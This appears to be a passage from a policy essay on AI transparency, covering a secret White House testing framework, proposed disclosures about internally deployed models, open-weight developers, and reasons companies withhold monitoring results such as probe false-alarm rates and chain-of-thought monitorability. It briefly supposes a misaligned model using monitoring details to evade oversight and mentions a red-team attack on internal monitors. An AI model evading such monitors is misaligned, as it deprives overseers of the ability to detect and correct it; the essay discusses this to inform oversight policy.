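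The federal government has moved further towards secrecy. Axios reported in August 2026 that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objects that outsiders would not know the criteria, the evaluators or the results. He accepts that some details could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide basic definitions and criteria. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally wary of regulation, so the objection does not come only from people who want stricter rules.

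His argument applies to internal indicators. A company could keep its probe's weights secret and still publish the probe's false-alarm rate, which would be of little use to an attacker.

### Models that stay inside the company

California requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, but not while the model stays inside the company. Yet internal models may write training code or generate data for their successors. The states require regular summaries of the risk from internal use, but developers send these to officials.

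The lead researcher behind the three access levels has also worked on what these reports should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cover any model that does sensitive work inside a company, even if the public can use it too. They propose four categories of disclosure:

- Capabilities, such as how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on benchmarks for AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
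- Usage, including the tasks they do, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations, including monitoring tools such as probes, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and scores for evaluation awareness and CoT monitorability.
- Governance, such as prohibited uses, who has access, and what the company does when it sees worrying behaviour.

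This is the most direct request for internal indicators among these instruments and proposals, but busy companies may not fulfil it. Charnock and colleagues recognise that the full list is burdensome, so they pick out four disclosures that they consider valuable and easy to make. These include the safeguards in place and the behaviours a company monitors, but not the monitorability scores. A company that followed the short list could say that it uses probes without reporting any results.

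They suggest a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a high-level version, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the system card because internal models change between releases.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, although they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. Outside assessment would help, and they cite a METR report that was the first to assess this risk across several companies. For that report, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) let METR work with the strongest models they had in-house. With such access, an evaluator could in principle apply the same method to all four companies.

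### Developers that release their weights

Open-weight developers leave out different information. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that anyone can check an open-weight model against its developer's claims. Under the EU Code, a company may meet its duty to give evaluators access by publishing the weights.

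But a release usually excludes the training process and data, so only the developer can say whether graders saw the model's reasoning. The developer also can't see how other people use the model after release, so any description of how it monitors reasoning would mostly cover training and its own services.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release adds, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. They may be right, but internal indicators matter most for loss of control. An open-weight developer could reduce every risk on the list without learning anything about its model's evaluation awareness.

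### Why developers hold back, and the replies

Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason for withholding information. Details of where a company uses its models could reveal its research strategy, and news of a large shift of computing power to internal use could push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish general summaries, delay sensitive details, or give them to regulators and evaluators under confidentiality agreements. The objection is stronger for some internal indicators than for others, since a description of the architecture is valuable to a competitor but a probe's false-alarm rate probably is not.

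Security is a better reason for secrecy in some cases, because a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. But outside scrutiny also finds weaknesses. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Together, these points favour showing the details to a few trusted people.

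Bad publicity is harder to deal with because it falls on whoever discloses most. Suppose one company searches its training logs, finds that graders saw the chain of thought in 2% of episodes, and publishes the figure, while a competitor never checks. Critics can write about the first company's mistake but have nothing to report about the second, whose record may be worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. Confidential reports reduce the embarrassment but prevent the public from comparing companies.

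Common disclosure duties make admitting a problem less damaging to a company, because its competitors have to answer the same question. The three state laws create such duties for frameworks and risk summaries, but not yet for internal indicators. A company that publishes only a brief summary can comply as fully as one that also publishes its probe results, so the more open company still attracts the criticism.

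To change this, a rule would have to name the specific item developers must disclose. For example, it could require every large developer to publish the share of reinforcement learning episodes in which graders saw the chain of thought, or to state publicly that it has not checked.
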